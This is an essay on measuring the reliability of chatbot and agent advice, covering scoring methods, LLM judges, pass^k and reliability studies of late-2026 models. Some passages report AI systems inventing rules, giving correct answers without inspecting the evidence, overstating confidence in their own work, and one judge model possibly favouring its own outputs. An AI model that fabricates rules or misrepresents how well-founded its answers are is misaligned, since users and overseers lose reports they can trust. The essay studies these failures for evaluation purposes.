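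To get past the opening questions from Aimee and Ruth, the researchers told them that the user was currently safe and that their guidance would not put the user at risk, and asked them not to request further details. GPT-4o and Claude were instead told to put the victim's safety first. The experts then marked answers down on safety for missing warnings. The finding that the specialised assistants were no better than the general ones is therefore hard to interpret, because in ordinary use Aimee and Ruth might have asked about the danger before answering.

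The researchers screened 1,133 people for the survey and obtained valid responses from 114 who had experienced this kind of abuse. Each participant rated five answers on how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult following it would be. More than 87% of ratings for Claude and Aimee were at least "somewhat confident", compared with 72% for Ruth. Aimee had the highest average confidence and the lowest average difficulty, although the experts had judged its answers the least safe. Participants did not rate flawless answers significantly higher than flawed ones, but the comparison included only 22 flawless answers and could easily have missed a difference.

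Participants were more discerning in their comments than in their ratings. Fear of escalation came up 72 times. One participant, reading GPT-4o's suggestion to get a separate phone plan, pointed out that the spouse paid the bills and that the change "could lead to an argument". The experts wanted the assistants to give this warning. The participant knew the marriage well enough to supply it, but someone who had not yet thought about the spouse's reaction would have needed to hear it from the assistant.

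Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and the generation of models behind the two specialised assistants. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most of them newer, on 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, including harassment. An automated grader scored each answer against an expert checklist for that question. The average score was 82%, but one answer in ten scored below 65%. GPT 5.0 had the highest average, 87%, and about 7% of its answers scored below 65%. Newer versions of a model mostly scored within three points of older ones, though Qwen improved by 16 points.

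These scores cannot be compared with the abuse study's 86% rate of imperfect answers, because an answer can earn most of its points while missing a crucial warning. They suggest that most security advice from models is now good, but that a minority of answers are still poor. The models in HelpBench also have successors, which may have reduced that minority further.

### Compared with what?

One objection is that people and websites also give bad advice. A friend may be just as likely as a chatbot to suggest a VPN, and the first search result may come from a company that sells one. If these sources are worse, a person could be right to use a chatbot even though its answers are often incomplete.

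A fair comparison of chatbots, human advisers and web search would use the same questions from the same people, and only the help those people could really get. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues knew of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in technology-facilitated abuse, so many victims can't realistically turn to an expert. The comparison would let human advisers and chatbots ask follow-up questions, and let people search the web as they normally do, opening several pages and comparing them. Raters who did not know where the advice came from would then judge what would happen if the person followed it. They would also have to count delay and the harm of getting no answer.

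Neither of the NYU group's studies makes this comparison. Both check answers against authoritative sources, which can show that an answer is deficient but not that a person would have done better elsewhere. Tabassum and colleagues come closer. They took 2,797 questions from posts on a Reddit forum about stalking and examined the webpages people would find through Google, the replies on Reddit, and the answers from three general-purpose models and two chatbots for survivors. In the sample they checked by hand, 17.3% of webpages, 13.3% of Reddit threads and 19.6% of chatbot answers contained damaging guidance.

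Chatbots have the highest figure, but the researchers do not rank the sources overall, for good reasons. They collected 250 chatbot answers, and even if the figure rests on all of them, its margin of error is about five percentage points either way, which is enough to cover the result for webpages. Webpages and chatbot answers are also hard to compare one for one, because someone who opens five pages has more chances to meet damaging guidance and more chances to notice that the pages disagree. The other sources have their own dangers. About two-thirds of the questions led to at least one webpage with a link that several security scanners flagged, and more than a fifth drew at least one toxic comment on Reddit. The study did not include human advisers, so it does not show whether a chatbot is safer than a helpline worker or a well-informed friend.

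## How a single answer is scored

GPT-4's answers to the 900 security questions could be scored at 98% if every relevant answer counts as good, or at 46% if an answer must meet all four of the researchers' criteria. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark because a program can compare letters. Advice is harder to mark because a right answer can take many forms, and the evaluator has to decide how much a single error should lower the score.

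Suppose a town's rule for appealing parking fines is "Appeal within 28 days of the date on the notice, using the online form." One model's answer to a driver is "You can appeal within 28 days of the date on the notice, using the online form." Another model's answer is the same except that the limit is 60 days. A driver who relies on the second answer and waits until day 40 has lost the right to appeal.

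### Five ways to mark the same answer

The simplest method counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, here the town's rule. A common version of the score is

2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The rule has 14 words and each answer has 16. The right answer shares all 14 and scores 93%, while the wrong one shares 13 and scores 87%. A third model might reply, "The deadline is four weeks from when the council issued it; file your challenge on its website." This is correct, but it shares only three words with the rule ("the" twice and "on") and scores 19%. Word overlap therefore gives high scores to official-sounding phrasing, which a plausible wrong answer can easily have.

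Embeddings handle the paraphrase better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, and developers train the program to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual score for two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. But this score mostly reflects whether an answer is on topic. The 28-day and 60-day answers are about the same thing in nearly the same words, so both would typically score close to 1, and an evaluator would struggle to find a cutoff that passes one, fails the other and still accepts paraphrases.

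An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers, usually against a rubric (a written marking guide). If the rubric covers only clarity, relevance and helpfulness, the two answers deserve the same mark, and the judge is measuring how plausible they are to a machine reader. If the judge also receives the town's rule and must check whether each answer agrees with it, a capable judge should tell the two answers apart.

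A checklist splits that decision into items an expert has written for the question. Here the expert might give five points for the 28-day limit, three for the online form and two for the date the period starts. The right answer scores 10 out of 10, and the one with the wrong deadline scores 5. The checklist rewards correctness but gives partial credit, so on a longer list an answer with the wrong deadline might lose only a twentieth of the marks.

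The 60-day answer fails under the all-pass standard. This standard comes closest to operational reliability, as long as the list contains what the reader needs and little else.

| Method | "28 days" | "60 days" | What it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 93% | 87% | Similar wording |
| Embedding similarity | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Being on topic |
| LLM judge, general rubric | Same mark | Same mark | Plausibility |
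| LLM judge with the rule supplied | Correct | Incorrect | Correctness, if the judge is accurate |
| Expert checklist | 10 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 | Correctness, with partial credit |
| All-pass standard | Pass | Fail | Correctness and completeness |

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applies a large expert checklist to 5,000 health conversations. For judging the replies, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. An LLM judge checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. Negative points let physicians penalize an error according to the harm it could do. If the parking checklist had a criterion worth −8 points for giving too long a deadline, the 60-day answer would score −3 out of 10 instead of 5.

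When HealthBench launched, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 60%, while GPT-4o scored 32%. In August 2025 OpenAI reported 46.2% for GPT-5 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. These models are now old. The scores are averages of points, so 60% does not mean that 60% of replies were safe to follow. A model could score 60% by leaving minor gaps in every reply, or by giving perfect answers six times in ten and useless ones the rest of the time.

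### Saturn's money questions

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) applied the all-pass standard to financial advice in the UK. The company asked each of 18 models 121 questions five times, producing 10,890 answers. The questions covered subjects such as pensions, mortgages, student loans and debt. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). The 17 models still in service passed 43% of the time on average. They passed 12% of the time on hard questions, which combined several tax rules and needed precise figures, and 54% of the time on the easiest.

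Claude Opus 5 with reasoning did best, scoring 61% overall and 33% on hard questions. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%, so people who can't afford an adviser may also have to rely on chatbots that fail more often.

A 12% pass rate is compatible with answers that are mostly right. If a hard question had ten required elements and errors were independent, a model that got each element right 81% of the time would pass about 12% of the time. The breakdown of failures also suggests that many answers were partly right.

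| Reason for failure | Share of failures | Implied share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way no other category covers | 37.1% | 21% |
| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3% |
| Used an outdated rule | 2.3% | 1% |
| Other reasons | 36.1% | 21% |

The last column is each share multiplied by the 57% failure rate, assuming that each failed answer has one main fault. Under that assumption, omissions account for more than half of the failures. If Saturn had passed every answer in the top two rows, the average would have risen from 43% to about 75%.

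Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers and has more than 750 advice firms as customers, so it stands to gain if people distrust general chatbots. Its own team also decided what each answer had to contain. This conflict of interest doesn't make the results false, but the 43% depends heavily on the team's choices, because a longer list of requirements would lower every model's score.

### Whether an incomplete answer is wrong

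Randall's headline calls the failed answers "wrong", and Saturn's summary says that the models "made mistakes" 57% of the time. Some answers certainly were wrong. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes a pension tax error by Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have led to a £17,500 charge, and an invented rule that graduates could stop repaying a student loan if they moved abroad.

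Other cases are harder to classify. Some models advised people in debt to pay off their highest-interest debts first. This saves money for someone who can also pay the rent, but someone behind on rent or council tax may face eviction or a visit from bailiffs. The general rule is sound, but the advice leaves out the exception for people in arrears, who need it more than the rule.

The consumer organisation Which? separates "glaring errors" from "incomplete advice" in its test of chatbots, although it warns that incomplete answers can mislead too. How graders treat incomplete answers can change a model's score considerably. In *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, an LLM judge and human raters disagreed on 11.7% of GPT-4o's answers. In nearly all of these cases, the humans accepted the answer and the judge rejected it, for example because it was consistent with the facts but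 not specific enough. GPT-4o's accuracy was 72% according to the humans and 62% according to the judge.

It is fair to call an answer "wrong" when what it omits would lead the reader to do the wrong thing. An answer that omits the shorter deadline for claims against a public body is wrong for someone hit by a city bus. "Wrong" is too strong when the answer omits a warning the reader doesn't need. Saturn's 57% probably includes both kinds, so it would be more accurate to say that these answers "failed an all-pass test" and to publish alongside that figure the share that contain a false statement.

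### Scoring claim by claim

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, took a more lenient approach to a similar subject. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, use them to write 22,066 pairs of questions and expected answers. The model wrote for invented people of different ages, incomes, education and regions, and imitated the style of real questions on forums such as Reddit. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, so the quality of the rest depends mostly on Qwen.

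The scoring has three steps. A small classifier first removes abstentions. A language model then splits both the expected answer and the tested model's answer into single claims. Finally, an LLM judge decides whether the expected answer supports each claim in the tested one. If the expected answer contains *K* facts and the tested answer makes *N* claims, of which *S* have support, then

precision = *S* ÷ *N*

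recall = *S* ÷ *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer has 10 facts and a model makes 20 claims, 15 of which are supported. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 1, and its score is 0.86. The 60-day parking answer contains three claims, two of which are right, and scores 0.67.

A weakness of this recall is that it counts supported claims rather than the facts they cover. A long answer can make ten supported claims about only eight of the ten facts and still get full marks for recall, even if one of the missing facts is the deadline. A true and useful claim also counts against a model if the expected answer doesn't mention it.

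Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models on up to 7,355 questions, without giving them the gov.uk pages. Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model's median was higher than its average because a minority of poor answers pulled the average down. ChatGPT 5.2, for instance, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81.

The models also said too much and almost never declined to answer. On average, their answers contained between 5 and 17 more claims than the expected answers, and Haiku's were the longest. Abstention rates ranged from 0% to 1.4%. Since the classifier wrongly flags about 0.7% of real answers as abstentions, most of these rates are hard to distinguish from zero.

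Haiku 4.5 came first in CitizenQuery and last in Saturn's test, where it failed 82% of the time. The two tests used different questions and compared it with different models, but the scoring probably explains part of the difference in rank. A long answer with many correct claims scores well when each claim earns credit, but one missing figure can make it fail a test that requires every check to pass.

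The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was another possible source of error. It is a small model that was also one of the 11 under test, and its scores put it third, ahead of all four ChatGPT models. Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers, but they report that its verdicts were close to those of human checkers on a sample of 100 outputs from different stages of the scoring.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

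Evaluators usually defend an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but this figure can be misleading. If experts consider 90 of 100 answers correct, a judge that passes every answer agrees with them 90% of the time but detects none of the errors.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict, then

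κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the judge that passes everything, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.9, so κ is 0.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 LLM judges. On MT-Bench, where human experts had picked the better of two answers or called a tie, the judges' raw agreement with the experts was between 79% and 85%, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. With three possible verdicts and a one-in-three rate of chance agreement, 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78. The raw figure leaves out the comparisons that humans called ties, and κ appears to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from ties that the judges failed to recognise. Both chance agreement and the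 omission of ties make the raw figure overstate how well the judges match people.

A judge can also predict people's preferences well without reliably identifying correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences. It ranked twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, with a κ of 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88 on JudgeBench, so the best judges of early 2026 were already good at identifying correct answers.

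Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily reliable either. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when Norman and colleagues asked again, but on JudgeBench it changed 37% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. Extra length made human readers more confident in Steyvers and colleagues' study, but it had almost no effect on any of the 21 judges. The tests of these judges all used one prompt and turned the models' reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, and judges that reason at length may do better. The tests also compared pairs of answers, whereas a checklist is applied to one answer at a time.

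Studies of single answers suggest that an LLM judge's agreement with human raters depends heavily on the criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Agreement between the judges' majority vote and human raters ranged from a κ of 0.34 on one criterion to 0.97 on another. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found that its judge agreed best with human reviewers on structured criteria and worst on presentation and form. It should therefore be safer to have an LLM judge score an item such as "gives the 28-day limit" than one such as "explains the appeal well".

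Experts disagree with each other, so the human standard is uncertain too. One model judge in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Adding more judges may not help, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 50 medical answers that the stricter of two clinicians rejected. A panel of four models that needed only two votes to accept an answer made this mistake 16 times. Requiring all four to agree roughly halved that number. The two clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often (κ = 0.47).

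### Right answers without evidence

Even a perfect judge of correctness would give full marks to a lucky guess. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) measured how often this happens when AI agents look for faults in data systems. In its main example, a company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table several steps earlier supplies the previous day's exchange rates. One agent opens the exchange-rate and payment tables, follows the connection to the revenue figure and names the faulty table. Another reads only the dashboard figure and a log, and names the same table.

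Kwok and colleagues planted the faults themselves, so they knew the cause and a chain of objects that would establish it. They recorded what each agent inspected and computed

evidence recall = objects inspected on the chain ÷ all objects on the chain

A correct diagnosis counts as unsupported if its evidence recall is below one half. The careful agent in the example scores 1 and the guesser scores one third. The main measure is the share of correct diagnoses that are unsupported, so wrong diagnoses don't affect it.

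Seven proprietary models each made 128 attempts. On average, a model found the right cause 48% of the time, and 18% of its correct diagnoses lacked support. More accurate models did not have a clearly lower rate of unsupported correct diagnoses. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate, at 69%, and 15% of its correct diagnoses were unsupported. For the other six, that rate was between 16% and 23%, although their accuracy ranged from 20% to 64%.

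All 75 unsupported diagnoses were among the 326 correct ones that agents made in cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message. In cases like the dashboard, where a number was wrong but nothing reported an error, all 105 correct diagnoses had support. In further tests, vaguer descriptions of the problem reduced both accuracy and lucky guessing, which suggests that agents were often inferring the cause from the wording of the error. Experienced engineers do this too, and it can be a sensible shortcut, but a similar message may have a different cause next time.

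The measure recognises only one chain of evidence per fault, so it may count an answer proved by other evidence as a guess. It also counts a guess as supported if the agent opened the right tables but did not use what was in them.

Rewarding agents for inspecting the evidence also improved their answers. After Kwok and colleagues trained a smaller model this way, the share of its correct diagnoses that were unsupported fell from 16% to 5%, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 37%. Training the same model to imitate worked solutions instead raised the unsupported share to 52% and lowered accuracy to 17%.

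## Reliability across repeated and reworded questions

A model that answers a question correctly once may answer it wrongly the next time. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Saturn asked each of its money questions five times, but many benchmarks report accuracy from a single run.

Evaluators who repeat a question can count success in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. If a model has the same chance p of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, then

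pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model solves a task 90% of the time, its probability of succeeding at least once in five tries (pass@5) is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 0.99999, but its probability of succeeding all five times (pass^5) is only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Pass@k suits people who can check each attempt, such as a programmer who runs tests on the code. Someone who asks about a deadline gets one answer and usually can't check it. Pass^5 is the chance that five people who ask the same question all get the right answer.

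Two models with the same overall accuracy of 90% can differ in both pass@5 and pass^5. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, its pass^5 is 0.59. If it is always right on nine questions in ten and always wrong on the tenth, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 0.90. Evaluators can only tell these models apart by repeating the questions.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks, running each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only 9. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks, and on all five runs for 15. Opus averaged 67% and Astra 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus would be the better choice for someone who can test several attempts, and Astra for someone who needs the first attempt to work. The researchers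 chose tasks that are hard for current models, so both would probably do better on ordinary programming work.

Rerunning a whole benchmark can hide this variation. Of the seven models, Claude Fable 5.1 had the least steady scores on individual tasks but the steadiest overall score (±0.4 points), because its good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

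Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors look at more than an average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from such fields and applies them to AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions.

| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when run again? | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
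| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | 1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity) |

The consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions are from run to run and how much its costs vary. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Their safety formula has a similar weakness, since an agent that does the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that does the mildest kind in 4%.

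The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

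Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers turned off random token choice where a model allowed it, but outcomes still varied. Tiny rounding differences on busy servers can cause this. The agents also worked from five rewordings of each task, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations such as "pls". In other runs, the researchers injected faults into about one tool call in five or changed details such as date formats. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and an LLM judge looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

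Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability rose much less, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved and agents broke fewer rules, but consistency changed little. Most agents already handled tool faults and changed formats well, which left little room to improve.

Rewording the questions caused more problems. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request allows only a few sensible sequences of actions, while a slightly different reading of an open question can lead to a different search. Requests for advice often seem closer to the open questions. Some of the loss may also come from rewordings that changed the meaning, because the researchers filtered out only stray formatting and very short versions.

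### An agent's confidence in its own work

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were poor at both calibration and discrimination when judging a model's answers. An agent's confidence in its own answers can be good on one of these measures and bad on the other. Suppose two models each give 100 answers and get 70 right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration (1 is perfect) | Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | Predictability |
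|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% on right answers, 85% on wrong ones | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The first model's confidence matches its average accuracy but does not show which 30 answers are wrong. The second is overconfident about its wrong answers, but a user could find all of them by checking every answer rated 85%. Their predictability scores are almost identical, so the combined score does not distinguish between these two kinds of confidence.

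Among the real agents, newer ones were generally better calibrated. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some recent models got worse. Even on τ-bench, the agents were severely overconfident, and for most of them, using confidence to choose which results to trust worked about as well as choosing at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Even a better-calibrated agent's confidence may therefore not show which of its answers are wrong.

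### Consistent but wrong

The outcome-consistency formula comes from the variance of a result that is either right or wrong. If p is the probability of a right result, the variance is p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 when right and wrong are equally likely. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

| Share of runs that succeed | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
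|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.00001 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99999 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A system that is always wrong gets a perfect consistency score of 1, as does one that is always right. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure to be independent of accuracy because people can work around an agent that always fails on the same tasks more easily than one that fails at random. They also argue that low consistency could have exposed the problems with New York's MyCity chatbot before launch. But the measure would only have caught answers that varied, so the chatbot would have passed if it had told every shopkeeper that they could refuse cash.

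An agent can score high on the other measures too and still be almost useless. Suppose it solves the same one task in a hundred on every run and under all conditions, and always reports 1% confidence. Its outcome consistency and robustness are both 1, and its predictability is 0.99.

The formula may also explain part of the slow progress on consistency. If an old model fails a task on all five runs and a new one succeeds on four, the consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. They also note that some agents may have been more consistent on GAIA's harder questions because they reliably failed them.

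Reliability engineers traditionally avoid this problem by including success in the definition. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes reliability as performing an intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions. A system that is always wrong does not meet this definition. Rabanser and colleagues reply that nobody has settled what counts as failure for an open-ended agent, or which conditions it should handle. Their objection is fair for an agent browsing the web, but weaker for a question with a known rule, where a wrong deadline is clearly a failure. For such questions, pass^k is the more useful measure.

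Pan and colleagues also recommend reporting how often every repeated trial succeeds, and they count a trial as a success if the system detects that it lacks support for an answer and abstains. They add two dimensions, recoverability (whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure) and governability (whether people can audit and constrain the system over time). In their view, test results apply only to the exact configuration tested, so a company that changes its chatbot's model, instructions or documents should retest whatever the change affects.

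### Different wordings of the same question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from two factual benchmarks (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K and MATH-500). They turned off random token choice so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, varying the sentence structure or the tone. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same thing as the original, and another model checked whether the two implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, and their judgments agreed with the automatic checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

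Strict accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly under every tested wording. Best-case accuracy is the share it answers correctly under at least one. GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on factual questions was far below its best-case accuracy.

| GPT-4.1 | Original wording | Average over wordings | Best-case accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
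| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 84.6% |

On MATH-500, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 84.6% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered every wording of it correctly. Another table in the paper gives this strict accuracy as 88.1%, so the fall was between six and ten points, or 9 to 14 of the 143 questions. The tables differ more on GSM8K, where Qwen 3 32B's strict accuracy is 67.9% in one and 86.0% in another, so the exact strict figures for mathematics are uncertain.

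Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, even though many individual answers changed. Qwen 3 1.7B, a small open model, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and when the researchers took its most common result across all wordings. But the two results differed for 23% of the questions. Some answers became right, about as many became wrong, and others switched between a wrong answer and an abstention.

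Strict accuracy is very sensitive to flawed paraphrases, because a single one can fail the whole question. On GSM8K, the reviewers agreed with the automatic checks 92.4% of the time, and each question had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If every disagreement reflected a flawed paraphrase and these flaws were spread randomly across questions, about half the questions would contain at least one. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1's original and most common results differed fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For GPT-3.5, it stayed just under 13%. Flawed paraphrases therefore seem to explain a good part of GPT-4.1's instability on this benchmark but almost none of GPT-3.5's. They are a less likely explanation for the 18-point fall on TruthfulQA, where agreement was 98%.

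Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as evidence of knowledge that a model has but does not always retrieve. To help models retrieve it, they had seven models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. Six gave more correct answers, but some also guessed much more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, its score would have fallen from −30 to −56 per hundred questions. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points of accuracy with almost no increase in wrong answers.

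Answers to medical questions also depend on wording. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found that models varied greatly in how stable their answers were across equivalent wordings, and that models specialised in medicine had no consistent advantage. Training a model on medical text therefore may not make its answers steadier.

### What late-2026 models still get wrong

The main tests by Faghih and colleagues cover models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, none newer than 2025. Current models are much more reliable, but still not perfectly reliable on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

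The prompts form 136 families of four similar problems, and each model attempted every prompt six times. A prompt's pass^4 is the share of all possible groups of four runs in which every run was right. If five of the six runs are right, a third of the groups contain no wrong run, so pass^4 is 0.33. Multiplying the values for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that four runs of each are all right, 16 in total.

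| Model | One run | Four runs of one prompt | Four runs of all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8% of the time on a single run and gets all 16 runs right 92.4% of the time. If its failures were independent across runs, the second figure would be about 70%, but they mostly recur on the same prompts. Its scores for one run and for four are almost the same, so repeating a question would rarely expose a mistake.

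Success on similar questions is also weak evidence that an answer is right. In 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, each of the top 12 models failed on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three on all six runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's score for whole families was 18 to 20 points lower at a low reasoning effort, so someone using a faster setting may get noticeably less reliable answers.

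These results probably make the models look worse than they would on typical questions. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The top nine models got all 16 runs right on 83% to 97% of the families without images. Refusals account for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall. The four prompts in a family can also have different answers, so the study measures reliability across similar problems rather than across rewordings of one question. People working alone without tools solved 91% of the original prompts from which the researchers built the families.

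### Whether reliability needs its own measure

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy until models are perfect, because two imperfect models can have the same accuracy and fail in different ways. If a model always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its users can give those tasks to a person, but they can't do this when failures are random. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, but only for a perfect model. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by claiming certainty every time. They reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

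Newer evidence partly supports the objection. GPT-6.2 Astra is the most accurate and the most consistent model in Kelly and colleagues' study. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that had added hazards. It counted a loss of capability when a model no longer solved a task on any of four attempts, and a loss of reliability when the model still solved it on some attempts but not all. Each of the 13 models tested this way lost more capability than reliability, so repeated attempts would not have recovered most of the lost successes.

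The programming results support the reply, since Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar average scores but differed widely in how often they succeeded on all five runs. Greater capability may eventually make such differences unimportant, but for now a buyer comparing the two models would need repeated runs to see them.

Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that their dimensions are not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful, and an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt badly to surprises. They reply that people can weight each dimension differently, or leave it out, depending on the application. This seems right for advice too. An assistant may vary its examples and the order of its points, but it should give the same deadline for appealing a parking fine every time.

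The deadline a model gives has to be correct as well as consistent. If the model always gives 60 days when the town allows 28, a driver who asks again will get the same answer and may take it as confirmation. Comparing the answer with the town's published rule would reveal the mistake.

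## Specifications, grounding and the argument for relying on them

### What counts as a specification

A specification is a document that determines what is correct. The town's published rule on parking appeals is one, because the town sets the deadline. A driver can check a model's answer against the rule to find out whether the deadline is wrong, while agreement with a friend's recollection would prove little.

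Standards bodies use the word "specification" more loosely. According to *Specification*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), the international quality management standard ISO 9000 defines it as a "document stating requirements". A definition from the engineering association IEEE, reproduced by the software company Squoring, adds that the document should state them in a "complete, precise, verifiable manner". Neither definition mentions who issued the document or whether it is still in force, and someone acting on advice needs to know both.

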